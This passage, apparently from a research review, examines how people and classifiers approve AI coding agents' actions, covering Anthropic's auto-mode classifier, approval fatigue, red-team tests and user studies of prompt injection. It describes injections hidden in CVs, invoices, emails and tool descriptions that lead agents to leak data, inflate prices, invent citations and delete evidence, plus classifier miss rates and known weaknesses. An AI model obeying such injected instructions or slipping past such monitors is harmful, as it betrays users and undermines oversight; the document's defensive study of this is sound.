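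The experiment also counted only approvals of the dangerous command as errors, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers blocked.

### What a second check adds

The published counts show how far the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
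| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, they would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%).

The gain is small partly because the testers blocked few commands of any kind, but they did even worse on those the classifier missed. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. They caught six, or 5%. Most of the commands they stopped were probably so blatant that the classifier stopped them too, while some of those they missed may have looked harmless to anyone judging by the text. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic's article has no results for individual commands.

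The result would be much worse if the person could overrule the classifier. If a command ran whenever either of them allowed it, together they would have stopped only 137. A user who knows that a classifier has objected would presumably look harder than the testers did, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

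Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything they see. A plan also describes what they want built, which they know well. But a developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure how closely people look for danger.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports in which agents damaged files, and lists problems with user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files.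 Some reports had both problems.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risk is enough.

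Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode on real projects, which the experiment did not cover. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manual-approval sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

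### Why people stop reading warnings

In psychology, habituation is the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats. It differs from tiredness because a habituated person can still respond fully to something new. Approval fatigue, as developers call it, probably includes both.

In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Activity in visual areas, among others, kept falling over the six showings. The warnings produced a stronger response than the ordinary screens in a few regions, but it faded in much the same way. Activity also rose in regions linked to mind wandering. The study did not measure decisions, but in one experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges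 and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures.

This doesn't yet explain Anthropic's result, because no tester had seen the dangerous command before. *The Fog of Warnings*, a 2019 study by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, found that habituation to one message can carry over to another that looks like it. In the study, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box reported their score, and they had to click to continue. Each participant saw one security warning, after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

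Two of the warnings closely resembled the score box. The more similar one was a request to share the user's location. The published odds imply that about 25% of people clicked through it when it came first and 46% when it came fifteenth. The click-through rate did not increase significantly for two warnings that looked quite different from the score box. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They reacted to the duck about as slowly in fifteenth place as in first, so they had not simply started to rush through everything.

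In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of prompt as dozens of routine ones. A developer who has learned to dismiss that prompt may do so even when the command is new to her. This suggests that prompts for dangerous actions should look different from routine ones, though they would have to stay rare to keep their effect.

Habituation may also affect slower kinds of review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. As reviewers gained experience, the number of comments per review on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers were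 not becoming more lenient in general.

However, the agents may have improved, so it may have been sensible to approve more and comment less. The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which the researchers attributed to longer queues rather than closer reading. They had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether reviewers had become habituated or had good reason to trust the agents more.

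### A game with 409,000 decisions

People do better when they know they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% for the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

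| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task's scope | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players were good at spotting commands that destroy things and much worse at spotting those that expose private data. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script a project has stored as "analyze". The game's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script also sent data to an outside server, but most players apparently didn't read the log or didn't understand it. Players missed the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks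 that steal data or run untrusted code.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They stopped the agent from fetching packages from a company's internal server in 59% of cases, and from clearing out a folder of old build files, a routine task for developers, in 45%. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

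Players approved a request to display the shell's settings file 45.9% of the time. This request had no single right answer, because it exposes passwords if the developer keeps them in that file and is otherwise harmless. The computer's owner would know whether the file contains passwords, but neither the player nor a classifier could tell from the command.

About 34% of the game's commands were threats, far more than in practice, and players knew it was a test. Suppose a reviewer catches two-thirds of threats and wrongly blocks a fifth of safe commands. In 1,000 of the game's commands, she would make about 227 correct blocks and 132 wrong ones. If only one command in 1,000 were a threat, she would make about 200 wrong blocks and at most one correct one. Most people would soon stop blocking anything, so reviewers probably miss a larger share of threats in everyday work than in the game.

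The game is also a poor test of fatigue. Players averaged about ten decisions per run, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The players' miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end, but Wauters points out that they may have been rushing as time ran out. The comparison between types of threat is more useful, because all the players worked under the same conditions.

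### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project, since a developer can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files outside the project and the creation of sub-agents. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

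The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so a hijacked or overconfident agent can't argue that an action is safe. It also removes tool results, such as the text of web pages and files, because injected instructions usually arrive there. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but the agent's attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned is enough to justify a block.

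Without this material, the classifier can't tell, for example, whether an agent cancelling a job with a particular number found that number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. Adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the user has work that a command would erase.

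A second safeguard, a content scanner, does look at tool results and adds a warning for the agent if they appear to contain an injection. When an orchestrator gives work to a sub-agent, the classifier also checks the hand-over. The sub-agent receives the orchestrator's message in place of the user's, so without this check, a task the user never wanted would look authorised.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags something, the model processes the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. The rates below come from the version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

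| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to steal data, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 500 ordinary actions, the filter alone would wrongly block more than 40, while both stages together would wrongly block about two. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% comes from a small sample, but Anthropic calls it "the honest number" because the actions in it came from real sessions.

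In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, which the user could have quickly confirmed or denied. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic has added hard denials for some actions, especially sending code or passwords outside. The classifier should never lift these, even if the user asks, so to proceed the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This extra step matters because the testers were willing to approve many of the blocked commands.

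After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated run, it stops. After the experiment, this looks unwise, because a person takes over just when the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't. But the user has seen few prompts that day and knows something has gone wrong, so she may be more alert than the testers were. Anthropic has not published a test of this.

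The system now reaches most of Claude Code's users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, at least for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

### Apollo Research, Trajectory Labs and other tests

Anthropic had two outside organisations test auto mode before changing the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

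Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks had been used by Anthropic to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot to develop methods for testing such monitors. The attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier misses danger in ordinary use.

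Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whole agents against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Successful attacks would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
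| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the Claude models already resisted all but about one attack in 1,100 without auto mode. Codex's automatic reviewer had more attacks to stop, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often with it than with full access.

The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models tested or to auto mode. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, which lacked safeguards found in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison between the two companies is already out of date.

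In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Outside research later that month showed that attackers could still compromise the system, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

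An independent test in October examined commands that are dangerous because of the code they run, like the most-missed command in the permission game. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool did what the user asked but also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

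The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the effects to a model. If the model decides not to keep them, Caper undoes the command. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both systems used the same agent and the same decision model, so the improvement came from seeing what the command did. Neither model was Anthropic's, so the 62.7% wasn't measured on the product that Anthropic's customers use.

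This may help explain why the testers and the classifier missed so many of the same commands. If two commands look identical and only one does harm, even a careful person or a good classifier can't tell them apart without more information. Caper can't undo anything that has already left the isolated copy, such as a message to an outside server, so it has to block the command's network access while the command runs.

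### Keeping people on high-stakes actions

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on) themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Its earlier engineering article says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

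The testers added only six blocks to the classifier's 937. Whether those six justify human review depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and, for every 1,053 dangerous commands, a person stops six that the classifier would have let through. Human review then prevents harm about once in 175,000 commands. If each review takes £1 of a developer's time, it is worth doing only when the harm would cost more than £175,000. Losing a customer database could easily cost that much, unlike losing a scratch file.

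A person who answers few prompts may also do better than the testers did. If she caught half of the commands that the classifier missed, the threshold in this example would drop to about £18,000. Nobody has measured how many she would catch, but the research on habituation gives some reason for optimism if the prompts are rare and don't look like the ones she dismisses all day. Limiting reviews to production systems keeps the prompts rare, and the classifier can check commands on other systems.

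The user also knows things that the classifier doesn't, such as what she meant by "clean up", whether the job belongs to a colleague and whether last night's backup worked. The classifier's most common mistake in real sessions concerned consent, which only she can give. Users' high rejection rate for plans suggests that the question put to them should be about the outcome, such as whether they want to erase last month's orders, rather than the wording of a command.

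Unlike the classifier, the person reads the agent's explanation of its proposed action, and that explanation can mislead her. When the coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for approval, they presented a stranger's software as a maintainer's suggestion. An agent's ordinary answers can mislead a user in the same way. For a high-stakes action, she should therefore get the facts from a source other than the agent, such as a list of affected records produced by conventional software, and have enough time to read it.

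## The "Are You Sure?" study of users deceived through their agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) tested how often people notice agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker manipulates an agent and the agent's work then misleads the person who asked for it. This deception can be less obvious than the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, which was on the screen for anyone to read. The study adds to the thin evidence that Franklin and colleagues had for human-in-the-loop traps.

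### Nine compromised assistants

The researchers recruited 329 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 303 after excluding those who rushed, used the wrong agent or gave useless answers. Most were experienced users. About half used language models every day, 39% had IT or technical jobs, and 89% had a degree. Each spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The tasks included realistic materials, such as a working email inbox.

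| Task | How the agent was compromised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert | An odd spelling in a letter |
| Choose a job candidate | Invisible text in a CV | The agent overrates that candidate |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | A falsely high risk score |
| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code | A flawed assessment |
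| Answer a question with sources | A malicious page in the search results | The agent stops searching and invents citations |
| Get advice on a software package | A false guide in the agent's knowledge base | The agent recommends a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Poor separation between the two jobs | The flight booking mentions heart surgery |
| Answer email | Instructions in an incoming message | The agent sends out private details and deletes the evidence |
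| Compare two ride services | An instruction in one service's tool description | The agent adds $10 to the rival's fare |

In the researchers' checks, the manipulation worked on GPT-4o 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant received a bad result. The study therefore measures what people do after an attack on their agent has succeeded. Newer models resist more of these attacks, which makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't make people better at recognising them.

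### How many people noticed

A questionnaire on each task asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. They counted participants as having identified the attack only if they could also correctly describe what had gone wrong.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Among those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% identified the attack. The abstract presents 8.6% as the rate for all participants, but the rate across all three groups was 14.1%. These appear to be rates per task. The paper also classifies 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. This figure is presumably higher because each participant had three chances to notice one.

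Even the low figures may include false alarms. No group used an uncompromised agent, so it isn't clear how many people would have answered "Unsure" about ordinary output. The questionnaire also revealed each manipulation after asking about it, which may have made participants more suspicious when they answered about their next task. But a tutorial had encouraged them to concentrate on finishing the tasks, which probably made them less likely to notice the manipulations.

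Participants rated the false depression score as the most serious of the nine problems, at 4.33 out of 5, yet only 7.3% noticed it. Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely. The ratings can't support this, because participants gave them after the questionnaire had told them about the manipulation. They may not have sensed any danger while writing the report.

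### Why delegation lowers suspicion

Most people know that an unexpected email might be a trick. Someone who has given an agent a job is more like a manager waiting for a result, and Li and colleagues argue that her main question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The false information also comes from an assistant she chose, so her usual caution with strangers doesn't protect her. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly because no group received the same false information without an agent.

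Other interviews fit the explanation. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they looked closely at an agent's work only when it failed. One had started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

In the ride task, the user may see little sign of the deception. Suppose the traveller lands in Lisbon and asks her agent for the cheapest car to her hotel. MetroHail would charge $24 and QuickRide $28, but the description of QuickRide's tool contains an instruction for agents to add $10 to MetroHail's fare. The agent reports $34 for MetroHail and $28 for QuickRide, and recommends QuickRide. The recommendation follows from the reported prices, both companies are real, and the car arrives, so she has no reason to suspect that she paid $4 too much.

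Li and colleagues identify six ways users fail, and all of them could occur on this trip. The traveller is tired and thinks only about getting a car (task-focused tunnelling). She checks that the agent has the right hotel and takes the rest on trust (partial verification). The agent has saved her from opening two apps, which matters more to her than a vague worry about security (utility override). A notice that agents can make mistakes reassures her, because it suggests that the developer is careful (transparency preference). The agent has always been good at finding flights, so she assumes it is also safe (algorithmic adherence). After several trips without trouble, she stops checking altogether (vigilance degradation).

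Based on participants' comments, the researchers argue that these failures reinforce one another, starting with the agent's usefulness and ending with the user leaving every judgement to it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study did not observe the sequence because nobody used the agents for more than one short session.

Blaming the user for all of this is also a little harsh. Even if the traveller avoided all six mistakes and read every word of the answer, the false fare would still look real. To catch it, she would have to open MetroHail's own app, which is part of the work she gave the agent.

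### Technical experts did no better

Participants with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than the others, whichever warning they saw. With the disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for the others. In the task with the malicious software package, no experts noticed the attack, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's work but assume the agent produced it honestly.

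The evidence for a paradox is weak. The disclaimer group contained 69 experts and 114 others, so a gap of less than three points could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave one set of tasks, on software and medicine, to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts and non-experts did not face the same mixture of attacks. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

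About three-quarters of participants were confident before the study that they could spot problems in an AI's output, but they noticed problems no more often than the rest. Participants who distrusted the output during a task noticed problems more often (23% compared with 7%), though their distrust may have been a result of noticing something odd rather than the reason they noticed it.

### Which warnings helped

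Only 24% of participants in the disclaimer group said they had noticed the disclaimer. A second group saw a small reminder beside every answer, and 20.0% of them noticed something wrong. When the agent produced suspicious output, a third group had to acknowledge a dialog box before continuing. In that group, 25.0% noticed something wrong and 17.2% identified the attack.

The benefit of the interruption depended heavily on the task.

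| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare two ride services | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A participant can look up a citation or reread a letter in a moment, but checking a fare or an email's authenticity takes longer. The interruption group had 60 members according to the paper's tables, or about 20 for each task, so 15% is only about three people. (The text describes three groups of roughly equal size, but the overall rate of 14.1% fits the tables.)

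The researchers could also time the interruption to appear when the output was suspicious, because they had planted the attacks. A real product would first have to detect the problem, and the scanner that Choi and colleagues tested missed every one of their forgeries. Even with this timing, three-quarters of the answers in the interruption group reported nothing unusual.

Some warnings backfired. Participants who saw the reminder or the interruption but still missed the attack often said they trusted AI more afterwards. One said the alerts made them feel safer. A warning that doesn't help users spot an attack may therefore leave them less careful next time.

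Li and colleagues are more optimistic about letting people experience a simulated attack. Among participants who had the reminder or the interruption, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. But participants who said at the start that they checked often were no more likely to notice an attack than the others, so a promise to be careful is weak evidence that someone will be.

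### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists found similar problems long before language models. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), divides automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system doesn't flag). The review found both kinds of error in beginners and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. It also describes complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because other tasks compete for their attention, and which practice alone does not overcome.

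The traveller who books QuickRide makes an error of commission. In the email task, the user makes an error of omission, because the agent reports that it has answered the messages but doesn't mention the one it sent to the attacker. Participants shown the disclaimer noticed the two attacks at similar rates (7.9% and 9.3%), so neither error was clearly easier to avoid.

The two cases call for different remedies. Checking the fare against a second source would expose the wrong advice. But the email user has no suspicious claim to check, and looking through her inbox wouldn't help because the agent has deleted both messages. She would need a reason to investigate and a record of sent mail that the agent can't alter.

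People also follow wrong advice when they can see the evidence for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

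| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, though the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. This need not conflict with Li and colleagues' result, because radiologists are trained to read the kind of image they were judging, while programmers don't learn what MetroHail charges from their training.

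### Watching Operator deal with manipulative websites

In Li and colleagues' study, participants mostly saw what the agent gave them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, published at the CHI 2026 conference, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let people watch the agent work. They studied dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. These designs weren't meant to hijack an agent, but the study tests whether a supervisor catches a trick aimed at either the supervisor or the agent.

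Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Each task used a different imitation website with one dark pattern. For the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator's screen beside its written plan. They could pause the recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement.

Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result accounts for some of these differences. The largest improvements, the weakest results and both declines are below.

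| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
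| Misleading claims about other users | 100% | 90.9% |

Human oversight doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers chose Operator because it did best of six agents tested alone. In that test it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns, and in the other five it stopped and asked the user what to do. Those five tasks also had the lowest success rates when people were supervising. On average, people avoided the manipulation in them 33% of the time alone and 54% of the time with Operator. So it helped that Operator stopped to ask, but people still often accepted the manipulation when the decision was left to them. Many participants regarded compulsory registration as normal, much as the agents in the LoginTrap experiment accepted a login they didn't need.

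Supervisors did well when they stopped the agent at the first sign of something unexpected, such as when it accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could avoid a manipulation this way without recognising it. This habit would also stop some harmless work, but the study did not measure how much.

Overseeing the agent took attention and effort. Participants said they had not noticed anything manipulative in 66% of the oversight tasks, up from 59% when they worked alone. Part of that small rise may have come from Operator avoiding some of the tricks. But several people described looking only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants had trouble switching between the plan and the live screen, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out whether it had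 picked the cheapest product left them with less attention for the page.

### What the person can still see

The two studies suggest that a person adds the most protection when the problem conflicts with something she already knows. The shopper knows that she wanted one item, so a second one in the basket stands out even if she has never heard of dark patterns. The traveller doesn't know MetroHail's fare, so she has nothing to check her agent's answer against.

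Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were very confident. Many ran checks, but only general ones that could not have revealed the fault. Asking people to check more would not have helped unless they also knew what to check.

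An agent's summary can leave out the evidence of a mismatch. A supervisor who watches Operator can see the ticked box, though she may be looking elsewhere. If Operator told her only that it had subscribed her to a channel, she wouldn't see the box at all. Evidence is also lost when an agent reports a ranking of job candidates without their CVs, or a total score without the patient's answers. Shorter summaries save the user time but give her less to check the agent's conclusion against, and longer ones don't solve the problem if a compromised agent writes them.

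People do better when an approval prompt itself shows that the agent is exceeding its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those given ordinary prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). Participants who had first written four permission rules of their own approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached a prompt. The rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

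### Volunteers and trained reviewers

The participants were not protecting their own money, patients or customers. A recruiter who must work with the person she hires has more reason to open the CVs than someone paid €9 an hour to play a recruiter for ten minutes. A trained reviewer may also know what a normal fare or score looks like, and her employer can give her access to records that the participants lacked.

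Other differences favour the volunteers. They worked with an unfamiliar agent for less than an hour, while a professional may have seen the same agent succeed for months and may be less attentive after answering prompts all day. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that training alone is unlikely to make up for this, and the radiologists were professionals doing their usual kind of work.

The results also vary so much with the set-up that no single one can predict how a company's reviewers would perform. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, while players of the permission game caught most threats. A company could measure how often its own reviewers catch threats by occasionally placing a harmless fake in their ordinary work, as the vendor in Anthropic's experiment did with its testers. The fakes would need to include false summaries as well as dangerous commands, because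 a reviewer who is good at spotting one may miss the other.

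## The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that shows consequences

Many of the people in the "Are You Sure?" study saw nothing on their screens that could have exposed the deception. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval prompt meant to supply that missing evidence. The prompt, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows how an agent's earlier steps led to the action now awaiting approval.

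### A permitted file for a permitted auditor

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile her suppliers' invoices and send the company's outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains an injection that makes the agent copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks her to approve sending report.csv to the auditor.

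That request looks normal because she has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is what she would expect. But if she approves it, the auditor receives the rows she wanted to keep inside the company.

An earlier prompt would not have helped much either. The agent has to read the invoices to do its job, and it might reasonably copy some rows into a working file before adding them up. Nothing leaves the company until the last step, and by then the prompt no longer shows where the file's contents came from.

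Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier ones. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A complete log of the agent's steps would contain the evidence of a cumulative violation, but the reviewer would have to find the two or three relevant entries and work out how they relate.

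### Four design principles

The ledger follows four principles, which the table applies to the invoice request.

| Principle | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | Her original restriction, word for word |
| Show the exact action | The tool, file and recipient, taken from a recorder instead of the agent's description |
| Combine the consequences | A statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor |
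| Keep every claim checkable | Links to the recorded steps behind the statement, with any gaps in the record marked |

The second principle matters even when nobody is attacking the agent. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action taken. In one case, the list gave 4 July as the chosen travel date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. An approval should also be valid only for the exact action the person reviewed, so that any later change to the action requires a new check.

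The combined statement describes what would happen without calling it a violation. The user still has to compare it with her restriction, which appears on the same screen. She can then decide that the auditor may have the rows after all, but she may also miss the conflict.

### How the monitor reaches a verdict

The statement comes from a monitor, a program that records the agent's tool calls and their effects. It never reads the agent's own account of its work. For each file, it keeps a list of the material the file came from, much as CaMeL labels data by origin. If the agent writes a new file *z* after reading sources *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file's ancestry *L*(*z*) includes the ancestry of every source:

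*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have opened a source without using it. The rule also can't settle the invoice case alone, because even a correct file of totals is derived from the raw rows. The monitor must also check how the agent made the file and whether the user's restriction allows it.

Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the likely effect and returns one of three verdicts:

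- **Unknown** if the record of the relevant steps is incomplete.
- **Violation** if the record is complete and the effect would break the user's policy.
- **Allowed** in all other cases.

The monitor checks for gaps first, so it doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. For example, if the agent had passed the rows through an outside spreadsheet service that the recorder couldn't observe, the verdict would be "unknown". The approval screen does not display the verdict, but a separate gate can use it to block the action.

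An "allowed" verdict depends on what the user thought to forbid. If she had forgotten to mention totals, sending the rows would have broken no rule. Her wording can also be ambiguous. If a supplier sent only one invoice, its total is the amount on that invoice, so even a file of totals would reveal that amount.

### The study with 80 volunteers

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each type of prompt. Each participant judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

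| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments of the tool call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger, with the same facts reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

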